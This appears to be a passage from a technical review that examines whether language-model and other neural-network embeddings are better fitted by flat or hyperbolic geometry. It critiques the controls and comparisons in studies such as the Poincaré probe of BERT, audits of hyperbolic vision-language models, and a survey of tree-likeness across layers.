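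Those reference spaces all had two dimensions. With 20 items, the count can reach 172 in hyperbolic space but only 151 in the flat plane. In four flat dimensions, up to 24 leaves can be as far from one another as from their root, so the limit for 20 items is also 172, although the full distribution of counts may still differ from that in hyperbolic space. A test on activations therefore needs flat references of high dimension, and preferably the Gaussian null model itself. Tabaghi and colleagues did vary the dimension for a data set of about 26,000 flatworm cells, and the best match was a sphere of about 1,000 dimensions.

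The topological test links every pair of items closer together than some threshold, fills in every group whose members are all linked, and counts the holes that remain. Repeating this as the threshold rises gives one Betti curve for loops, one for enclosed voids, and one for each higher-dimensional kind of hole. *ALBATROSS* (Stier, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by averaging the curves over at least 100 random subsets of 30 or more items. It then searches for the flat and hyperbolic models whose simulated curves are closest to these averages, and tests whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. The flat models have 1 to 100 dimensions by default. A third model shuffles the distance matrix.

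A match shows only that a geometry is consistent with the Betti curves. Stier and colleagues applied the test to activity in 392 regions of the human brain. Hyperbolic models were consistent with 353 regions and flat models with 166, while 39 regions matched none of the three models. Since 353 and 39 add up to 392, every region consistent with a flat model was also consistent with a hyperbolic one, and the test did not distinguish the two for those 166 regions. The hyperbolic search adjusted a noise level and two radii, while the flat search adjusted a noise level and a dimension. Stier and colleagues consider Betti curves insufficient and also ask for a theoretical reason to expect the geometry and evidence that it explains or predicts something.

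For activations, the flat models would need the same covariance as the real data, because by default they are uniform cubes. Noise also affects topological tests. Damrich and colleagues found that the usual method of detecting holes from straight-line distances could miss the 50-dimensional ring described earlier, because noise made all the distances too similar for the true loop to stand out from accidental ones. A topological test that finds no loop in noisy activations therefore does not rule one out.

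## What studies of neural networks found, and what their comparisons support

No published study appears to have fitted the distances among a language model's activations to flat, spherical and hyperbolic spaces of equal dimension and compared the errors. Researchers have trained probes on activations, audited models designed to be hyperbolic, and measured how tree-like the distances are without fitting them to a space. Related work covers brain responses, human judgments and image features. Most of these comparisons omit spherical space, and nearly all fail to rule out at least one rival explanation.

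### The closest work on language models

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) compares several shapes that labeled activations might form, including flat, spherical and clustered ones. For each shape, the method computes target distances from the labels and looks for a subspace of the activations that reproduces them, using stress to score the fit. The subspace is flat, so the comparison is about how the points are arranged in flat space, not which curved space describes them most compactly.

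Between 2 and 10 dimensions, stress hardly changes for any shape except equidistant clusters. The paper attributes this exception to the fact that at most m + 1 clusters can be equidistant in m dimensions. Given that limit, the clusters' stress should fall as dimensions are added, but the paper describes it as rising.

*H-Probes* (2026) looks for tree structures in reasoning and chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It trains a map into a five-dimensional space so that straight-line distances there match known distances. Such a probe can find a tree, but it doesn't test curvature without a comparison to a curved space.

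*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* compares flat and hyperbolic probes on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, and Qwen2.5, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The hyperbolic probes worked well at every layer. The flat probes did much worse at the final layer, but only in the reasoning model.

Hierarchy is unlikely to explain this difference. *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, the author's summary, describes the data as 1,000 logic problems whose steps form linear chains, and a chain fits exactly on a straight line. The probes had five dimensions and a fixed curvature parameter of 0.5. Mapping activations into the Poincaré ball also shortens very long vectors, so the flat probe may have failed because of the lengths of the final-layer activations. Training a flat probe on rescaled activations would test this.

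### The Poincaré probe of BERT

An older probe comes with more controls. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, adapted Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to hyperbolic space. Their Poincaré probe works as follows:

1. Multiply each word's activation by a trained matrix P, which leaves 64 numbers.
2. Map the result into the Poincaré ball, keeping its direction.
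3. Apply a second trained matrix, Q, with the hyperbolic version of matrix multiplication.
4. Train both matrices so that the squared hyperbolic distance between two words matches the number of edges between them in the sentence's parse tree.

The score is the percentage of the parse tree's edges that the probe recovers. Two of the inputs were controls. One was the bottom layer of ELMo, an earlier language model. That layer represents words without their context. The other control contained only word positions.

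| Input | Flat probe | Poincaré probe |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, no context | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| Word positions only | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| ELMo, with context | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The Poincaré probe did better than the Euclidean probe on all the contextual embeddings and worse on both controls. Chen, Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe finds syntax in BERT rather than learning to parse by itself.

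Two results in their appendix weaken the control. When they trained one probe to predict both distances and depths, the Poincaré version also gained on word positions, from 43.4 to 45.1, although it gained more on BERT-base, from 73.8 to 78.2. When they added a small recurrent network to the probe, the Poincaré version gained 5.7 points on ELMo without context and 7.5 on BERT-base. A probe with enough capacity can therefore benefit from a hyperbolic output space even when its input contains almost no syntax.

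The second matrix, Q, adds 64 × 64 = 4,096 parameters, which Chen, Fu and colleagues call theoretically redundant. Hyperbolic matrix multiplication maps a point in the ball back to the corresponding flat vector, multiplies that vector by the matrix and maps the result into the ball again. Applying P and then Q therefore has the same effect as applying the single matrix QP, and P alone could have taken that value.

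Chen, Fu and colleagues added Q for numerical stability, but it can still change which solution the optimizer finds. Suppose we replace a single number w with a product qp, and let g be the gradient with respect to w. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by −ηg, but it changes the product by about −η(p² + q²)g. That step is twice as large when p and q are both 1, and 18 times as large when they are both 3. With matrices, the size of the step also depends on the direction, so training moves faster along directions that are already strong. Chen, Fu and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each step, so these factors don't apply exactly, but the path still depends on the number of matrices.

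Their test of curvature makes Q an unlikely source of the gain. The score was best at a curvature near −1 and approached the flat probe's score as the curvature approached zero. If they kept both matrices throughout, Q gave no advantage in flat space, though it could still have helped the optimizer in curved space.

A larger parameter count doesn't explain the Poincaré probe's gain either. The flat probe pictured has 768 dimensions and 589,824 parameters, while the Poincaré probe's P and Q have 53,248 in total. The Poincaré probe also did better when both probes had the same number of dimensions, most clearly when that number was small.

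The probe matches tree distance to a squared distance. Coenen and colleagues proved that squared straight-line distances can reproduce any tree exactly in enough dimensions, and 64 dimensions are enough for a sentence of 65 words. The usual argument for hyperbolic space, that flat space cannot reproduce tree distances, therefore doesn't apply here. Any limit on the flat probe comes from what a linear map can extract from BERT.

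Hyperbolic space may still be more compact under this loss. Suppose two words are on separate branches, each nine edges from the root and so eighteen edges from each other. They should be √9 = 3 from the root and √18 ≈ 4.24 from each other. This requires an angle of 90 degrees between their directions from the root in flat space, but only 48 degrees in hyperbolic space. With few dimensions, many branches cannot all be at the required angle to one another. If their directions are otherwise random, the resulting errors in distance are about half as large in hyperbolic space as in flat space. This would fit the larger gain at low dimensions, and the explanation requires only that hyperbolic distance be a useful nonlinear function of the activations.

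The same paper's sentiment probe also suggests that the gain is not specific to trees. This probe predicts whether a film review is positive or negative, a label with no hierarchy. Accuracy was 81.7 percent in flat space and 84.9 percent in hyperbolic space with BERT-base's ninth layer. With the tenth layer, the figures were 83.5 and 84.2 percent, a difference of about seven of the 1,067 test reviews.

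Chen, Fu and colleagues say they cannot conclude that BERT's syntactic subspaces are hyperbolic. A spherical probe, or a flat probe followed by some other simple nonlinear function, would show whether negative curvature in particular is responsible for the hyperbolic probe's results.

### Vision-language models trained in hyperbolic space

Some models are hyperbolic by design. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, places images and captions in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together. MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP add a final step that maps the vectors into hyperbolic space with a learned curvature. They also train with an entailment loss, in which each general concept defines a cone that opens away from the origin and more specific items are penalized for falling outside it.

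*Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* audits seven released checkpoints of these models and versions trained from scratch for the study. The largest dimensionless radius for images was 0.37 in the audit's coordinate, or 0.36 measured along the surface. At that radius, curvature lowers the distortion of a tripod only from 1.155 to 1.149. In the released base-size MERU and HyCoCLIP models, the median ratio of hyperbolic to straight-line distance was 0.998 to 0.999, and for 95 percent of pairs the hyperbolic distance was within 0.26 percent of the straight-line distance.

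Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, trained MERU, HyCoCLIP, PHyCLIP and ARGENT on about 3 million image-text pairs. In the smaller version of each model, the curvature fell to the lowest magnitude the code allowed, 0.1, within the first tenth of training. The curvatures of all 64 hyperbolic factors in PHyCLIP reached this minimum. The radius of curvature is then 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16, so a point must be that far from the origin to reach a dimensionless radius of 1.

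They then tested whether the remaining curvature mattered. Removing the map into hyperbolic space after training changed average classification accuracy by at most 0.09 points and average retrieval scores by at most 0.23. They also trained flat versions from scratch with the same losses, data and schedule:

| Measure | Flat version better | Hyperbolic version better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average classification | 6 | 2 | 0 |
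| Average retrieval | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Hierarchical classification | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The first two rows count eight pairs of models, and the last counts five measures for each pair. Byrman and colleagues don't conclude that flat space is better, because the scores are close and they trained each configuration only once.

The entailment loss helps explain the fall in curvature. The half-angle of a cone is arcsin(2K/u), where K is a constant and u is the dimensionless radius in the audit's coordinate. As the curvature falls, u shrinks and the cone widens until it fills a half-space, so many items lie inside it whether or not the model has learned any order. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* finds that this loss was the main pressure on curvature during the collapse in the training runs it examined. But curvature also fell without the loss, and removing the floor did not make the models use more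 of the geometry.

The geometry a model is designed to use is therefore a poor guide to the geometry of its embeddings. If MERU or HyCoCLIP outperforms CLIP on a benchmark, the cause is more likely to be the losses, training data or scoring rule than curvature. MERU and HyCoCLIP embeddings also cannot be used as known hyperbolic examples to check the distortion test, because a flat space with enough dimensions would reproduce their distances almost perfectly.

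The audits do not rule out a hierarchy in some other form. The first audit tested whether general concepts lie closer to the origin, but it could reliably detect only effects of about 13.5 percentage points or larger, and the largest gap in a released model was about 5. Angles between vectors can also reflect a taxonomy even without curvature.

### When all points have the same radius

A large radius doesn't guarantee that a model uses hyperbolic space as intended. *Hyperbolic vs Euclidean Embeddings in Few-Shot Learning* (Moreira, Costeira and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers that learn new categories from one or a few examples. The classifiers' hyperbolic embeddings collected at the largest radius the code allowed. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, and moving points outward keeps lowering the training loss.

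When every point is the same distance from the origin, the hyperbolic distance between two points depends only on the angle between them, so it ranks pairs exactly as cosine similarity does. Distance from the origin then cannot encode a point's level in a hierarchy.

Moreira and colleagues found that flat embeddings scaled to a fixed length matched or beat these hyperbolic embeddings in most experiments. Earlier benchmarks had found a considerable hyperbolic advantage, but their flat baseline used squared distances and no fixed length. A better flat baseline removed much of that advantage, as in the WordNet dispute.

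*Structural Hierarchy and Geometry in Molecular Representation Learning* (2026) reports the same collapse. In its original hyperbolic model, every embedding reached the software's numerical limit, and the rank correlation between hyperbolic closeness and cosine similarity was about 1.0. Limiting the radius restored some variation in distance from the origin.

*What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* (2026) gives its flat and hyperbolic networks the same number of trainable parameters but warns that the comparison is not a pure test of curvature. In its settings, the flat network scales every output to length 1, while the hyperbolic network can vary its outputs' distance from the origin. With the paper's map, the dimensionless radius cannot exceed 2 × 0.4 × √c, which is 1.13 for one bird dataset, where c = 2, and 0.25 for the other, where c = 0.1. On the second dataset, the comparison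 is therefore mainly between a sphere and a nearly flat ball.

### The four-point survey of ten language models

The survey by Yang and colleagues covers far more models and layers than any of the probes. It contains 818,904 measurements, one for each combination of model, prompt and layer. For each measurement, the researchers sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens, estimated the Gromov hyperbolicity from straight-line distances, and divided it by the largest distance. Lower values mean the distances are more tree-like.

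They found that distances were far from tree-like in the middle layers and closer to those of a tree in the final layers. The medians for Qwen2.5-7B-Base were:

| Prompts | First (embedding) layer | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
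| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

The printed formula gives at most 0.293 for straight-line distances, so it cannot produce any of these values. Every final-layer median in their tables is above that maximum, and the lowest is 0.405.

The paper gives no other definition that would resolve this. Leaving out the factor of one half is not enough, and squaring the distances would raise the limit only to 0.5. Doing both would allow values up to 1, but a value of 0.995 would then require four tokens nearly at the corners of a square whose diagonals are both almost as long as the largest distance in the text. Most prompts seem unlikely to contain such a square, and the paper describes its distances as ordinary Euclidean ones.

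The published 0.995 may be related to very long activations, which push the printed formula toward 0. Sun and colleagues found such activations in most of the middle layers of Llama 2 7B but not at the end, and the plateau near 1 covers a similar range of layers. The published value might therefore be 1 minus the correct one, or the result of some other error that tokens with these activations trigger. If so, the correct scores would make the middle layers the most tree-like, though only because of the outliers. This is a guess without the code or the raw distances, but it makes even the direction of the main result uncertain.

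Some differences between models may remain after the error in the scores is corrected. In a follow-up with 50 prompts, the median final-layer score on HumanEval prompts was 0.665 for the base Qwen model and 0.422 for the version trained on code. For code that the models generated, the gap kept its sign when Yang and colleagues used cosine distance, centered the activations or scaled them to equal length. If the error doesn't change the order of the scores, the two models do differ, but the scores can't be used to judge how close either is to a tree. A control with random weights covered one architecture and two types of prompt.

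*Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* reports that token embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer, are strongly tree-like. This contrasts with the high first-layer values for three of the four prompt types above. The paper also finds that frequent tokens lie near the origin and rare ones farther out. Without a null model, noise could explain a tree-like score for such vectors.

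### Brain responses and human judgments

Chen, Stier and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *A Geometric Framework for Testing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Structure*, using fMRI recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. For each brain region, they averaged the responses to pictures of the same concept, calculated the dissimilarities between concepts, and fitted them in flat and hyperbolic space. Hyperbolic fits had lower stress in nearly all regions, but the two spaces preserved the order of the dissimilarities about equally well.

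Nearly equal distances could lower hyperbolic stress without improving the order of the fitted distances. Suppose 100 items are all equally far apart, and a fit places them evenly around a circle. After the best rescaling, the stress is 0.43 in the flat plane but 0.08 on a circle of radius 10 in H^2, because the hyperbolic circle compresses the range of distances. The order of the fitted distances is the same in both, because distance increases with the angle between the points. Noise in the brain responses could therefore lower hyperbolic stress in the same way, by making the measured distances nearly equal.

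Differences in dimension are another possible explanation. Chen, Stier and colleagues used the topological method ALBATROSS to choose the best number of dimensions for each model, but their abstract doesn't state whether the flat and hyperbolic fits had the same number. They report that the topological comparison favored hyperbolic space in some regions, including those that process high-level visual information. Comparing each region with a null model that has the same noise level would show whether this pattern is more than a difference in data quality.

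*Evaluating Human-Machine Representational Alignment in Hyperbolic Space* (Márton, Sartzetaki and colleagues, 2025) used human judgments instead of brain responses. Participants saw three objects and chose the odd one out. The researchers trained two 49-dimensional embeddings, SPoSE in flat space and HyPoE in hyperbolic space, to predict these choices. They also tested how well existing vision-language models predicted the choices. The table gives prediction accuracy in percent.

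| Model | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 51.70 | 51.70 | 54.37 |
| MERU | 51.50 | 51.52 | 54.60 |
| HyCoCLIP | 52.25 | 52.25 | 54.51 |
| SPoSE, flat | 63.98 | 63.98 | 64.74 |
| HyPoE, hyperbolic | 64.78 | 64.04 | 65.77 |

HyPoE beat SPoSE by 1.03 points on the test set of 15,640 triplets, but by only 0.06 on the validation set of about 450,000. Its lead was also much larger on the training set than on the validation set, which is what extra flexibility would produce. HyPoE did have more flexibility, because the penalty that pushed both embeddings toward using few dimensions per object was about 14 times weaker for HyPoE (0.00056) than for SPoSE (0.008). Training a flat embedding with the lower penalty would separate the effect of curvature from the effect of using more dimensions per object.

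For the existing models, Márton and colleagues used hyperbolic distance with the hyperbolic models and a negative dot product with CLIP, because these measures performed best. HyCoCLIP's lead over CLIP on the validation set is unlikely to come from curvature, since the audit found that distances in the released HyCoCLIP model are almost the same as flat ones. Unlike CLIP, HyCoCLIP also learns from matched image regions and phrases.

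### Image features and a tree of art styles

Flo and Grossmann (2026), in *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*, compared flat and hyperbolic space using a frozen CLIP model's features for 81,446 paintings in 27 styles. They trained a small network to place each painting near a prototype, a learned point that represents its style. A penalty pulled the distances between prototypes toward the distances between styles in a tree of art history that they built by hand. They trained 150 such models, in 2 to 64 dimensions.

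Tree distances were less distorted in flat space than in hyperbolic space. Among the models with the best classification accuracy in each space, average tree distortion was 1.742 in flat space and 1.861 in hyperbolic space, and worst-case distortion was 4.73 and 7.15, respectively. (Average distortion is calculated from ratios, so a perfect fit doesn't score 0.) Hyperbolic space can approximate any flat arrangement, so its higher distortion cannot be due to a lack of room for the tree. Training had to balance fitting the tree against classification, and that balance differed between the spaces.

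The hand-built tree may also be a poor target. Its distances had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with those of a tree built from the CLIP features. When Flo and Grossmann judged the models by rank correlation with the reference tree, the space that scored highest depended on which tree they used, and they don't claim that any one space best captures overall tree structure.

They do claim that hyperbolic space preserves local structure better. They measured how well each painting's five nearest neighbors recovered closely related styles, which they call sibling recall. In 18 paired comparisons, hyperbolic space led by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and it still led when they changed the reference tree.

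However, the hyperbolic models were also worse at classification, and sibling recall falls as accuracy rises across all the main results:

| Model | Accuracy | Sibling recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 8 dimensions | 59.8% | 0.195 |
| Hyperbolic, most accurate | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Nearest neighbors on the original features | 63.5% | 0.160 |
| Flat, 8 dimensions | 64.3% | 0.149 |
| Flat, most accurate | 65.9% | 0.136 |

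The pattern could arise because a more accurate model surrounds a painting with others of its own style, which leaves fewer of the five neighbor places for related styles. If neighbors of the same style count toward the five, worse classification alone would raise sibling recall. The flat models' recall was highest, at 0.221, in two dimensions, before their accuracy had leveled off. Increasing the hyperbolic curvature likewise raised recall by 4 to 5 points and lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The relation isn't exact, because a weak tree penalty slightly improved both measures in hyperbolic space. Comparing the spaces at equal accuracy, or leaving out neighbors of the same style, would show whether this explanation is right.

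The search was also unequal, with 72 hyperbolic models in the main comparison and 18 flat ones. Flo and Grossmann tried four curvatures for each dimension and random seed, and kept the best. Scores varied little between seeds, so lucky runs can explain only a small part of an 8.7-point gap. But choosing the curvature made it possible to trade accuracy for recall in the hyperbolic models, which wasn't possible in the flat ones.

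In two dimensions, the hyperbolic prototypes appear to form a thin ring, with an average radius of 0.561 in a ball of radius 0.577. Flo and Grossmann see this as a sign that the model uses the region where hyperbolic space has room to embed trees. The average corresponds to a dimensionless radius of about 4.2, so the geometry of these models is clearly curved, unlike that of the audited vision-language models. One standard deviation to either side corresponds to radii of about 3.6 and 5.8, so the ring is much thicker in hyperbolic distance than it looks in the picture. Checking whether a style's radius reflects its level in the tree would test the hierarchy directly.

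### The studies and their controls

None of the comparisons in the table includes a spherical fit of the same data. Several use held-out data, but none scores a fit on distances held out from a fixed distance matrix.

| Study | Comparison | Equal dimensions | Equal training or search | Evidence that curvature matters | Control without the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Fu and colleagues | Flat and hyperbolic probes of BERT | Yes, in one analysis | Extra matrix in the hyperbolic probe | Gain disappears as curvature approaches zero | Words without context; positions only |
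| *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* | Hyperbolic and straight-line distances between the same points | Yes | Not applicable | Almost none: radius at most 0.37 | Shuffled pairs, for the test of radial order |
| Byrman and colleagues | Vision-language models trained in each space | Yes | Yes, but one run each | Almost none: removing the map changes little | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Four-point measure, no fit | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Random weights, one architecture |
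| Chen, Stier and colleagues | Flat and hyperbolic fits to brain responses | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Márton and colleagues | Flat and hyperbolic embeddings of human judgments | Yes, 49 | No: penalty 14 times lower in hyperbolic space | Not reported | None |
| Flo and Grossmann | Flat and hyperbolic prototypes | Yes, 2 to 64 | No: 72 hyperbolic models, 18 flat | Large radius; recall changes with curvature | Training on a tree with a single level |
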